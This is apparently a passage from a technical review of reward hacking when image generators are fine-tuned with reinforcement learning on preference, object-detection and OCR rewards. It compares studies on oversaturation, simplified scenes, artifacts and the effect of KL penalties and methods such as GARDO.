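For the HPS run, Hong and colleagues plot only the first 1,200 steps because the metrics begin to collapse soon afterward. They don't say whether the HPS score also collapsed. If it did, the later part of the run was a training failure rather than reward hacking, since in reward hacking the reward keeps rising.

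Training on HPS can also improve composition. Jiang and colleagues also trained Janus-Pro-7B on single rewards, and with HPS alone its T2I-CompBench score rose from 0.636 to 0.813 for colors and from 0.206 to 0.238 for positions. Grounding DINO alone raised the position score to 0.304. They trained for 1,600 steps and also taught the model to write a short plan of the picture before drawing it. Either difference could explain why they saw a gain where Hong and colleagues saw a loss.

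### Oversaturated colors under HPS

The clearest exploit in the HPS run was color, which is visible in a single picture. Hong and colleagues describe colors so vibrant, lighting so dramatic and backgrounds so rich that the images looked unreal, along with less accurate object placement.

They judged saturation by eye, but it is easy to measure. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026), a study of training with and without reward models, computes the mean brightness, saturation, contrast, colorfulness and whiteness of 3,000 images per checkpoint, using the same seeds for every checkpoint. Such averages would also reveal drift too small to notice in a single image.

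Other studies support the link with HPS. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a flow-matching generator and also found oversaturation with HPSv2, the version Hong and colleagues used. When they used UnifiedReward instead, the images became unnaturally dark. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) compares preference rewards for inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of an image. HPSv2 favored bright light, vivid colors and intricate detail, while PickScore favored dim light, muted colors and simple scenes. An ensemble of reward models fell in between. The direction of the drift therefore depends on which preference model supplies the reward.

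A reward's effect also depends on the model's original style. In the earlier *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), training the BrushNet model with HPSv2 made its already vivid images excessively bright and garish. The same reward suited FLUX.1 Fill, whose images were plain before training.

In Hong and colleagues' study, oversaturation comes from the preference reward, not the compositional ones. They describe no oversaturation in the runs on Grounding DINO or ORM alone, where the images became flatter. No published run on a compositional reward alone seems to have produced oversaturated images.

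Adding Grounding DINO to HPS did not remove the saturation. Hong and colleagues attribute this to training still favoring gains in HPS, and the advantage formula may be why. Once every image in a group contains the right objects, Grounding DINO gives them all the same score and only HPS still varies. The differences in HPS are tiny, but dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies them. As the generator gets better at drawing the objects, more groups have identical detector scores, so HPS determines more of the updates.

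Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the oversaturation in their own runs to this magnification. They instead compare the images in a group two at a time and reward each image according to the share of comparisons it wins. But magnified noise would not push colors in any particular direction. Colors would drift steadily toward vividness only if HPS scored vivid images at least slightly higher, and a comparison model with the same bias could produce the same drift.

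### Simple scenes under Grounding DINO and ORM

With Grounding DINO or ORM as the reward, the generator drew simpler scenes centered on the requested objects. Hong and colleagues describe the images as flatter, less varied and less realistic than before. They attribute this to both rewards depending on whether the objects are recognizable. The detector's rules don't penalize an empty background, and a cluttered one makes the detector more likely to miss something.

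A related bias exists in CLIP, the network behind HPS. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) approximates CLIP's score for an image $v$ and a text $t$ as

$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}}$$

where $I(v;t)$ is the information that the image and the text share, and $I(t)$ and $I(v)$ are the total information in each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain image has 9 units of information, of which it shares 4 with the prompt, and a detailed one has 25, of which it shares 5. Leaving out $I(t)$, which is the same for both, the plain image scores 4/√9 = 1.33 and the detailed one 5/√25 = 1. The detailed image matches more of the prompt and still gets the lower score. The formula does not apply to Grounding DINO or ORM, but it shows how a reward for matching the text can penalize everything the text leaves out. The taste of HPS for rich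 backgrounds suggests that fine-tuning CLIP on human choices can reverse this bias.

Whether simplification counts as reward hacking depends on what the user wanted. The prompt "A photo of a cow" does not mention a meadow, so a cow on a plain background is a fair result. The fall in HPS during these runs is weak evidence that the images got worse, because HPS scores tend to be higher for images with rich backgrounds. The fall in DeQA is better evidence, since DeQA measures distortions and damaged texture. A single simple picture looks ordinary, so the change is visible only when someone compares many images with those of the base model.

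Jiang and colleagues provide firmer evidence for the loss of variety. They generated ten images for each prompt and computed the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct images among the ten. The score was 6.98 for the base model and 6.26 after training without the written plan. With the plan it rose to 8.20, because the plans varied.

Jiang and colleagues also had eight graduate students rank images from four of their runs by visual appeal alone, with 3 points for first place and 0 for last. The two runs with combined rewards scored highest, with 2.06 for HPS, Grounding DINO and a VQA model together and 1.94 for HPS with Grounding DINO. A run on a single compositional reward came close at 1.78, but the results table lists that reward as ORM and the appendix lists it as the detector. In either case, training on a single compositional reward does not necessarily make images ugly.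 The run on the VQA model alone scored 0.22, so its image came last at least 78% of the time.

### Structural artifacts under every reward

All four runs produced structural artifacts that a person can see in a single image. For "a photo of a cup above a tennis racket", the racket came out bent or in some other impossible shape. "A photo of a person right of a bear" could produce a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues also list extra heads, duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines and objects with broken edges.

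Duplicated and distorted objects were especially frequent with the Grounding DINO and ORM rewards, even for the prompt "a photo of a cow". A second cow does not lower the reward under the rules in *T2I-R1* unless the prompt gives a number.

Hong and colleagues attribute the artifacts to a blind spot that the rewards share, and the many ties in their paired-image test fit that explanation. But their experiment is much better suited to explaining differences between the runs than similarities. Saturation appeared with HPS and not with Grounding DINO, so the reward must be responsible. Merged bodies appeared in every run, but every run also used the same generator, Janus-Pro, which may have drawn bodies that way before any training. The paper's main set of example images can't settle this because it compares models trained with and without ArtifactReward and leaves out the base model.

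### Realism before and after training

Hong and colleagues tested the trained models on WISE, a benchmark of 1,000 prompts that require knowledge of culture, science, or time and place. For example, the prompt "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o grades each image for consistency with the intended content, realism and aesthetic quality. If the rewards made the artifacts worse, the realism scores should have fallen.

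| Training reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.445 | 0.517 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.442 | 0.580 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.478 | 0.570 |

On the 1B model, realism and consistency both rose under every reward. This does not fit well with Hong and colleagues' conclusion that each reward improves its own metric and degrades the rest. GPT-4o's aesthetic grade also rose, from 0.379 to 0.440 with Grounding DINO, although the aesthetic score had fallen in that run on prompts of the type used in training. The 1B model may have been so weak at the start that almost any sensible reward improved it.

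The 7B model started with higher realism, which fell under HPS and Grounding DINO but rose under ORM and the combined reward. Only the fall under HPS, of 0.073, is large enough to trust. For grades between 0 and 1 on 1,000 independent images, the standard error of the difference between two averages is at most 0.022. The fall under HPS is more than three times that, while the fall of 0.030 under Grounding DINO and the rise of 0.033 under ORM are each about one and a half times it. This rough calculation ignores variation between training runs.

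The WISE results therefore support one clear case of reward hacking under the stricter definition, which requires the trained model to end up worse than the base model. That case is the 7B model trained on HPS. Its realism grade fell, but the grade does not separate the effect of garish colors from that of malformed objects.

Hong and colleagues also used EvalAlign, a benchmark with a grade for faithfulness, meaning how well the content of an image matches reality. This is closer to a measure of artifacts, and it barely moved. On the 1B model it was 0.764 before training and between 0.756 and 0.784 afterward. On the 7B model it went from 0.869 to between 0.854 and 0.896. (The 7B figures for Grounding DINO and for the combined reward are identical to four decimals, both with and without ArtifactReward, so one pair may be a copying error.)

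The most direct evidence comes from ArtifactReward, a score that Hong and colleagues computed throughout training and that is higher when images have fewer apparent artifacts. They report that none of the four rewards raised it meaningfully at either model size, which supports the claim that training did not reduce artifacts. An increase in artifacts should have lowered the score, but they do not report a drop.

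A moderate increase in artifacts could still have gone unnoticed. In the four printed pairs from the paired-image test, ArtifactReward averages 0.82 for the clean images and 0.38 for the flawed ones. If the share of flawed images rose by ten percentage points, the average score would fall by about 0.04, or by less if the printed pairs have a wider score gap than most. To settle this, annotators would have to mark the artifacts in images from the base and trained models for the same prompts. On the present evidence, artifacts persisted while the rewards rose. This failure to improve does not meet this report's definition of reward hacking.

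### ArtifactReward and its limits

ArtifactReward uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an off-the-shelf vision-language model, without changing its weights. The reward compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the two possible answers to its question about artifacts:

$$r = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

If "yes, there are artifacts" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the reward is 0.25.

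Hong and colleagues tuned the question mostly with a program, which started from a one-line question about unrealistic artifacts and collected the images that the model misjudged. A language model then criticized the question based on samples of these errors and rewrote it to address the criticisms. The program kept the best-scoring versions and repeated the cycle. One resulting version also includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements.

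Hong and colleagues then repeated the training with ArtifactReward added to each of the four rewards and to the full T2I-R1 reward, which in Jiang and colleagues' final version consists of HPS, Grounding DINO and a VQA model, without ORM. The table gives the changes in the WISE grades compared with training on the same reward alone.

| Reward before the addition | Realism, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetic, 1B | Aesthetic, 7B |
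|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | +0.125 | +0.186 | −0.065 | −0.072 |
| Grounding DINO | +0.145 | +0.113 | +0.067 | +0.003 |
| ORM | +0.085 | +0.056 | +0.004 | −0.014 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | +0.096 | +0.077 | −0.075 | −0.088 |
| T2I-R1 | +0.064 | +0.053 | −0.048 | −0.073 |

Realism rose in all ten comparisons, and consistency rose in nine. Faithfulness on EvalAlign also rose in every comparison, for example from 0.757 to 0.930 with HPS on the 1B model. These faithfulness gains are much larger than any from the original rewards, so the generator could produce cleaner images, but the original rewards did little to favor them.

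The aesthetic grade fell noticeably only where HPS was part of the reward, and even there it stayed above the base model's. Hong and colleagues call the drop an expected trade-off, since the images lost their exaggerated colors. It could also be dilution, because adding any second term gives HPS less influence on each update. A run that added an unrelated reward to HPS would distinguish the two explanations.

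A generator could probably learn to exploit ArtifactReward too. In the paired-image test, ArtifactReward scored the flawed image higher in 39 of 202 pairs, and training could move the generator toward whatever those flawed images have in common. ArtifactReward's question also omits the prompt. An image of a blank wall has no malformed limbs and might score very well, so a second reward is needed to keep the requested objects in the picture. Combining ArtifactReward with Grounding DINO might still encourage simpler scenes, because a picture with fewer objects has fewer places for flaws to appear. The question also exempts deliberate artistic styles, so a generator that drifts toward flat, drawing-like images may avoid the penalty.

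Hong and colleagues' results show no sign of this. But GPT-4o, which graded the WISE images, is also a vision-language model and could miss the same flaws as Qwen2.5-VL. Hong and colleagues report no human comparison of the trained models.

A checker that examines one image at a time also can't detect some kinds of drift. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a generator that became too photorealistic during training, even for prompts that asked for a cartoon. Its developers could detect unrequested garbled text from a single image. To detect the drift toward photorealism, they gave a vision-language judge a second image, which the frozen base model had made for the same prompt, and had it check whether the trained model's image looked more like a photograph. ArtifactReward doesn't compare images this way, so it could penalize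 a bent racket but would have trouble detecting that the generator's scenes have gradually become simpler.

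## Training runs on detection and counting rewards

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro with rewards from the Grounding DINO detector. Most other work on detector rewards trains flow-matching generators with rewards from GenEval's own pipeline. Their pictures can also become simpler as the reward rises. Researchers disagree about how much a KL penalty prevents this simplification.

### Equal scores, different images

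Liu and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on the GenEval reward with and without the KL penalty. Both versions reached 0.95 on GenEval. To check for reward hacking, they also scored images made from DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts unrelated to GenEval's templates.

| Metric | Base model | Trained without penalty | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 4.07 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
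| Aesthetic score | 5.39 | 4.93 | 5.25 |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 21.16 | 22.37 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 2.94 | 3.51 |

Without the penalty, all five held-out metrics fell below the base model's, so this run meets the stricter definition of reward hacking as far as these metrics can show. With the penalty, DeQA and the aesthetic score fell slightly and the other three rose. Those three also depend on how well the image matches the prompt, so better composition could hide a small loss of quality.

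The two models look equally good on GenEval scores alone, so a GenEval score needs an image-quality score beside it, preferably measured on prompts outside the benchmark. Image quality in the unpenalized run also fell on DrawBench, whose prompts were not used in training.

Liu and colleagues compared the learning curves and found that the penalty does more than slow training down, so stopping an unpenalized run early would not work as well. Given enough extra training, the penalized model reached the same GenEval score as the unpenalized one with its image quality largely intact.

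### Flat drawings with plain backgrounds

Wang and colleagues give the clearest description of what goes wrong. They trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO as a comparison for their own method, GDRO. When the generator reached 0.85 on GenEval, its images had lost most of their detail. At 0.89, many looked like flat drawings, with plain backgrounds and objects out of proportion to one another. The prompts were for photos, such as "a photo of two trains" or "a photo of a yellow dining table and a pink dog", so a person can recognize this exploit from a single image.

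The detector reward does not penalize any of these changes. It gives no credit for a detailed setting, and an empty setting contains nothing the detector could mistake for another object.

Flat coloring probably helps with the color term of the reward. CLIP assigns a color name to the cut-out object, and the color of an evenly pink dog should be easier to identify than that of a dog with highlights and shadows. But GenEval's detector is less accurate on clip art, so the generator can simplify its images only as long as the detector still recognizes the objects.

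The wrong proportions are possible because no rule compares the sizes of objects. A wine glass as tall as a bear satisfies the prompt "a photo of a wine glass and a bear", and it is probably easier to detect than one of normal size. These explanations follow from the scoring rules, but Wang and colleagues did not test them by changing one rule at a time.

The high scores also suggest that some simplification was needed. GenEval's detector rejects many correct pictures, so a generator that scores 95% must draw what the prompt asks for and also avoid the overlaps and unusual viewpoints that cause those rejections.

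Wang and colleagues used UnifiedReward to measure the change on GenEval's test prompts. It gives three scores from 1 to 5.

| Generator | GenEval | Alignment with prompt | Coherence | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev (base model) | 0.62 | 3.30 | 3.62 | 3.24 |
| Flow-GRPO, 680 steps | 0.85 | 3.44 | 3.53 | 3.11 |
| Flow-GRPO, 920 steps | 0.89 | 3.45 | 3.51 | 3.09 |
| GDRO, 700 steps | 0.85 | 3.43 | 3.57 | 3.16 |

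UnifiedReward's coherence and style scores fell as GenEval rose, but by only 0.11 and 0.15 points in the run that Wang and colleagues call "severely hacked". Either UnifiedReward is not very sensitive to flatness or the printed examples are worse than average. Human ratings would help decide which, but Wang and colleagues' human comparison covered only their text-rendering models. Their method reduced the losses by roughly half at the same GenEval score.

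They also combined the scores into a "corrected score":

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r(\hat{u} - 3) + 0.2$$

Here $r$ is the GenEval score and $\hat{u}$ is the average of coherence and style. The average excludes alignment because alignment rises along with the hacking. GenEval's prompts contain no details that could go missing. For Flow-GRPO, the corrected score peaked after about 100 GPU hours and then declined while GenEval kept rising. By 920 steps, the corrected score was 0.464, almost the same as the base model's 0.465.

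That decline depends on the constant 3 in the formula, which Wang and colleagues chose because most UnifiedReward scores lie between 3 and 4. If the constant were 2, the corrected score would rise throughout, from 1.08 for the base model to 1.33 after 680 steps and 1.36 after 920. The separate coherence and style scores are better evidence of hacking, because they fall whichever constant the formula uses.

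### Duplicated and cluttered objects

GenEval's rules seem most open to exploitation through extra copies of an object, since the original pipeline checks exact numbers only for counting prompts. Hong and colleagues often saw duplicated objects in their Grounding DINO run. But the papers on *Flow-GRPO*, *GDRO* and *GARDO* do not describe duplicates or clutter in images from generators trained on GenEval, and Wang and colleagues describe pictures that became emptier.

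One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues' code also requires the exact number of objects on position and color prompts, which their description does not specify. Another is that the generator learns from the counting prompts to avoid extra copies and then does so on other prompts.

On the counting prompts, a clearly drawn extra object always lowers the reward. Vague extra shapes below the detector's confidence threshold don't affect the reward, so the generator would gain nothing by adding them.

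These studies document duplication for Grounding DINO, but it remains only a possibility for GenEval's detector. The detector already records every box, so researchers could easily check by counting the surplus boxes on two-object prompts before and after training.

### Whether textures fool the detector

Some of the damage is in the fine texture. He et al. trained SD3.5-M on GenEval without a penalty and reported noisy images with blurred backgrounds and Gibbs artifacts (ripples beside sharp edges). Patterns that mean nothing to people can mislead neural networks, so training might have produced a texture that makes the detector register objects that are not there. They describe reward hacking in general this way and give visual noise as an example of what a generator may learn to exploit.

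Researchers could test this with two simple experiments: filtering the texture out of a high-scoring image and scoring it again, and adding the same texture to an image that had failed. If the first score fell and the second rose, the texture would be fooling the detector. Liu, Wang, He and their colleagues do not report such a test in these papers. They infer that the texture fools the detector from the fact that the images look degraded but score well.

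Two results count against the idea that the degraded texture appears because it fools the object detector. Liu and colleagues' penalized model reached the same GenEval score of 0.95 with a DeQA score of 4.01, so a high GenEval score does not require degraded texture. He and colleagues also found noise and blurred backgrounds when they trained on an OCR reward, which involves no object detector. Texture could fool both of these very different checkers, but a common cause in the training method seems more likely.

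He, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *TempFlow-GRPO*, identify a candidate. (They are a different group from the one behind *GARDO*.) They added fresh noise at a single denoising step and measured how much the final reward varied. With PickScore as the reward, the variation was greatest in the first three steps, which establish the structure of the image, and close to zero in the last few, which refine its details. Yet Flow-GRPO gives every step the same advantage, and its updates are larger at the late steps. The size of the update at a step is proportional to

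$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta k\,(1-k)}{k}}$$

where $k$ is the proportion of noise in the image and $\Delta k$ is the step size. For steps of equal size, the factor is nine times as large at 10% noise as at 90%.

The late steps therefore receive strong updates from a reward they barely influence. Much of that signal is random, and over thousands of updates it could make the texture drift. A detector reward does not correct this drift as long as the objects remain recognizable, but a KL penalty does. This would explain why the penalty restored DeQA in Liu and colleagues' run without lowering the final GenEval score. On this account, the reward allows the noise but does not favor it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly either.

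### What the generator really learned

Most of the gain on GenEval probably reflects better composition. The strongest evidence comes from tests on prompts and objects not used in training. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on 60 object classes and tested it on 20 others. The table compares those results with the main model's results on the standard test.

| Prompt type | Standard test, before | Standard test, after | New classes, before | New classes, after |
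|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Color of one object | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Colors of two objects | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.77 |

The generator had learned something general about placing objects, since it could not have achieved this by memorizing how to draw particular pairs. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues trained it to draw two to four objects and then asked for five or six. Accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.48, but more than half the images still failed.

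These tests use the same detector as the training reward, so they cannot rule out tricks that work on that detector for any object. The T2I-CompBench++ benchmark has its own prompts and scoring, so it provides a more independent check. On it, the main model's score for two-dimensional positions rose from 0.285 to 0.545, and its scores for counting, colors, shapes and positions in depth rose by smaller amounts. The score for textures, meaning materials such as wood or fabric, fell slightly from 0.734 to 0.724. GenEval does not test materials, so training did not reward improving them.

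Even in Wang and colleagues' worst run, where the generator got worse at making photographs and produced flat drawings, its images scored higher on UnifiedReward's alignment measure than the base model's did. UnifiedReward does not use GenEval's detector, so this offers some independent support that the generator had become better at composing images to match their prompts.

### The dispute over the KL penalty

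Liu et al. conclude that very little reward hacking remains with the right penalty, although they acknowledge it still occurs on some prompts. Wang et al. still find hacking in models trained with Flow-GRPO. He et al. accept that the penalty works but object that it slows learning.

These studies differ in ways that matter for the comparison:

| Study | Base model | Prompts for judging quality | KL penalty (β) in the Flow-GRPO runs |
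|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | SD3.5-M | DrawBench | 0 and 0.04 |
| Wang and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev | GenEval test prompts | Not stated |
| He and colleagues | SD3.5-M | DrawBench | 0 and 0.01 |

Wang and colleagues' result does not contradict Liu and colleagues', because their Flow-GRPO runs may have had no penalty, or a weak one. They also used a different generator, and GenEval's prompts may reveal damage that DrawBench's do not. "A photo of two trains" doesn't specify the setting or lighting, so the generator can render both with almost no detail, while a more detailed prompt specifies some of that content. A penalized model might therefore do well on DrawBench and still draw flat trains. Liu and colleagues show images for GenEval prompts that keep their quality, but they report quality metrics only for DrawBench. Running those metrics on the penalized model's images for GenEval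 prompts would largely settle the question.

In experiments closer to the original, He and colleagues trained SD3.5-M for 2,000 steps in each of the following ways and measured quality on DrawBench. HPSv3 is a newer version of the HPS preference model. Diversity is the average difference between images for the same prompt, measured with an image-recognition network.

| Training | GenEval | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
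|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.63 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 4.80 | 0.73 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without its diversity term | 0.95 | 5.01 | 0.90 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 5.09 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

Image quality also fell in the unpenalized run, but ImageReward dropped by only 0.10, compared with 0.43 in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Both runs used the same base model and reached the same final GenEval score of 0.95, so the loss of quality at that score evidently varies between training setups. Diversity in the unpenalized run also fell by more than a quarter, a change that nobody could see in a single image.

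With the penalty, quality stayed at or above the base model's level on most metrics, but GenEval reached only 0.81. He and colleagues attribute the lower score to the penalty, but part of it comes from stopping at 2,000 steps. According to *TempFlow-GRPO*, Flow-GRPO reached 0.88 after 3,800 steps and 0.95 after about 5,600. The comparison is rough because steps in different papers may involve different numbers of images, but the penalized run was probably far from finished.

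The value of β is also misleading here. In the β = 0.01 run, He and colleagues did not divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. If that standard deviation is 0.25 in a typical group, dividing by it would make the advantages four times as large, so leaving out the division has the same effect on the balance between reward and penalty as raising β from 0.01 to 0.04. The two teams' penalties may therefore have been about equally strong.

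A counting experiment by He and colleagues shows the slowdown more clearly. They trained SD3.5-M for 2,000 steps on prompts for one to nine objects, then also tested it on prompts for ten.

| Training | 1–9 objects (trained) | 10 objects (new) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| No penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 |

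Generators trained with a stronger penalty had learned less by the end. The run with β = 0.01 scored 21 points below the unpenalized run on the trained counts, but did almost as well on ten objects, a count not used in training. Some of the unpenalized generator's gains on the trained counts therefore did not carry over to the new one.

### GARDO's selective penalty

GARDO is He and colleagues' attempt to keep the protection without the delay. To find the images with suspiciously high rewards, which are the only ones it penalizes, it computes an uncertainty score for each image:

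$$U = w(\tilde{R}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[w(\hat{R}_1) + w(\hat{R}_2)\right]$$

Here $w$ is the share of the other images in the batch that an image beats on a given score. $\tilde{R}$ is the training reward, and $\hat{R}_1$ and $\hat{R}_2$ are the aesthetic score and ImageReward. Suppose an image beats 90% of the batch on the detector reward, but only 20% on the aesthetic score and 30% on ImageReward. The last two average 0.25, so its uncertainty is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. An image that beats 90% on all three has an uncertainty of 0. The penalty applies to the tenth of the images with the highest uncertainty, and this share is multiplied by 1.1 or 0.9 when the average uncertainty leaves its recent range.

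GARDO replaces its reference model with a copy of the current generator at least every 100 steps. It also multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbor in the group. This reduces the advantage of images that closely resemble another, which explains the rise in diversity from 19.98 to 24.95.

GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval as fast as unpenalized training and did much less damage. He et al. say it does so without reward hacking, which is a little too strong. GARDO matches or beats the base model on the aesthetic score and ImageReward, but it also uses both to determine which images to penalize, so they are not fully independent tests. Among the independent metrics, CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, rose from 28.2 to 29.4, but HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 9.27 and PickScore from 22.40 to 22.34.

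The choice of those two models also limits what GARDO can detect. When many images have the same detector reward, it penalizes those with the lowest aesthetic and ImageReward scores, which should discourage noise and drabness. But in Hong and colleagues' paired-image test, the aesthetic score favored the image with structural artifacts more often than the clean one, so GARDO may do little about merged animals. Replacing the reference model also has a drawback, because it limits how quickly the generator can move away from the base model but not how far it eventually moves.

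Liu and colleagues' ordinary penalty gave a similar result at the same GenEval score of 0.95. ImageReward rose by 0.16 with the ordinary penalty and by 0.12 with GARDO, each relative to that study's base model, and PickScore barely changed in either. GARDO's demonstrated advantages are therefore speed and diversity. It is unclear whether GARDO also produces better images than a penalized run that continues to 0.95, because He and colleagues did not run that comparison with GRPO.

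They came closer with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement-learning method that trains the predicted denoising direction without computing the probability of each step. With β = 0.04, the generator's GenEval score rose from 0.72 after 400 steps to 0.90 after 1,200. Over the same period, the aesthetic score fell from 4.87 to 4.55 and HPSv3 fell from 11.51 to 10.04, so quality declined as the reward rose, even with the penalty in place. The final aesthetic score was below the base model's 5.07, but the final HPSv3 score was above the base model's 9.70, so the metrics conflict on whether the final images were worse than the base model's.

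The evidence supports Liu and colleagues on a fairly narrow point, that a suitable penalty prevents most of the measurable loss of quality on DrawBench when SD3.5-M is trained with GRPO. The penalty lengthens training and may not work as well with other training methods. The flat drawings from FLUX.1-dev are still a reason to test penalized models on the plain prompts used in training. The best penalty strength also depends on the task. GDRO has its own setting for how closely the generator stays to the base model, and Wang and colleagues found that GenEval needed a looser constraint than text rendering did, probably because correcting objects and positions changes more of the picture than correcting letters. Loosening the constraint further made training collapse.

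### Newer training methods

Several newer methods reach high scores faster, but speed is weak evidence about hacking unless image quality is also reported. *TempFlow-GRPO* gives larger updates to the early denoising steps and raised SD3.5-M to 0.97 on GenEval in 3,800 training steps. Its GenEval results table has no column for image quality. If updates to the late denoising steps cause the drift in texture, this method should reduce it, and DeQA scores for these images would help test that.

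In *Flow-DPPO*, Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained SD3.5-M, FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.2-klein-9B on the GenEval 2 score, which comes from a question-answering model instead of a detector. To track image quality during training, they also computed PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP scores on a separate set of prompts. These scores rose at first, then fell while the GenEval 2 score kept rising. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints could miss this decline, because the final images may still score above the base model's.

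Flow-DPPO replaces Flow-GRPO's rule for limiting each update. Flow-GRPO's clipping rule depends on how much the probability of a sampled denoising step has changed, which varies with the random noise in that sample. Flow-DPPO instead computes the exact KL divergence between the generator before and after the update. It blocks a change only if the divergence is above a threshold and the change would increase it.

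On SD3.5-M, this raised the final GenEval 2 score from 56.6% to 78.9% and halved the divergence from the base model, so a higher reward does not have to come with a larger departure from that model. Ping and colleagues report that the quality scores still declined, but by less.

They also trained on GenEval 2 together with PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP. Because those three quality scores were part of the reward, high values on new prompts are weaker evidence against hacking than high values on a held-out metric would be. The combined reward also lowered compositional accuracy. Flow-GRPO on SD3.5-M scored 39.9% on GenEval 2, compared with 56.6% when GenEval 2 was the only reward.

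One of the combined runs is relevant to the dispute over the KL penalty. Ping and colleagues compared three penalty strengths on FLUX.2-klein-9B and found that β = 0.001 reduced early overoptimization of PickScore and HPSv2 and led to a higher final GenEval 2 score than training without a penalty. The penalty may have helped compositional learning by keeping the generator from spending its early updates on the preference rewards, which were easier to raise.

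## Training runs on text-recognition rewards

An OCR reward, like a detector reward, depends on only part of the picture. When Liu and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on an OCR reward, text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.93 without a KL penalty and to 0.92 with one. On the DrawBench prompts, DeQA fell from 4.07 to 3.66 without the penalty, but only to 4.06 with it. DeQA fell much further, to 2.77, in their GenEval run without the penalty.

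These scores are a poor test for oversized lettering, the most conspicuous exploit of OCR rewards. A clean picture of a huge sign can get a high DeQA score, and most DrawBench prompts don't ask for any writing.

### Larger and straighter letters

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on 19,653 prompts, each describing a scene with a phrase written somewhere in it. They used the same seeds for every model, so comparing the images shows how much training changed each one. The letters became larger and bolder and turned to face the viewer, while other requested content shrank or disappeared. In one picture, a giant banner completely replaced a map.

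Another prompt asks for a jewelry store window with the words "diamond sale" on a decal, elegant lettering, a display of sparkling diamonds and soft lighting. The reward depends only on the 12 characters of the phrase. Suppose that one image has a small decal in thin letters in front of a full display, and the OCR program misreads one letter, so the reward is 1 − 1/12 = 0.92. In another image, thick letters fill the window and hide most of the diamonds, and the reward is 1.0. If half of a group looks like the first image and half like the second, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the first half had no text at all. Training then favors the thick letters, although most people would probably prefer the first image.

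The straightening has a similar cause, since the OCR program misreads some slanted text. It gave a score of only 0.50 to a correctly spelled but slanted sign from a generator trained with GDRO.

UnifiedReward's scores show how the pictures changed overall:

| Generator | OCR accuracy | Alignment with prompt | Coherence | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev (base model) | 0.58 | 3.26 | 3.76 | 3.26 |
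| Flow-GRPO, 160 steps | 0.87 | 3.29 | 3.73 | 3.18 |
| Flow-GRPO, 400 steps | 0.95 | 3.12 | 3.71 | 3.05 |
| GDRO, 300 steps | 0.87 | 3.28 | 3.74 | 3.24 |

Alignment rose at first because the words became more accurate, then fell below the base model's level as the rest of the requested scene disappeared. It never fell in the GenEval runs, which used plainer prompts. Since alignment rose at first, the early gain in OCR accuracy probably includes a real improvement in spelling. Much of the later gain, from 0.87 to 0.95, seems to come from text that is easier for the OCR program to read, and human judges mostly rated the trained versions as tied on text accuracy.

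DanceGRPO, a method similar to Flow-GRPO, led to much the same scores at an OCR accuracy of 0.87, so the drift is not specific to one training method. GDRO lost less style at that accuracy, likely in part because it trains on a fixed set of 16 pre-generated images per prompt. Flow-GRPO trains on its own latest images, so each round can start from the larger letters that the previous round favored. GDRO's combined score for accuracy and quality also declined late in training, so it did not avoid the problem entirely.

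A person can see the exploit in a single picture, but may need the prompt to recognize it, because large signs are not unusual. Wang and colleagues describe the enlargement from examples but do not measure it. OCR programs usually return a box around each piece of text, so researchers could easily measure the enlargement by comparing the share of the image that these boxes cover before and after training. The same measurement on a model trained with the KL penalty would show whether the penalty keeps lettering at a normal size, which Liu and colleagues' quality scores can't establish.

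### Gradual loss and collapse

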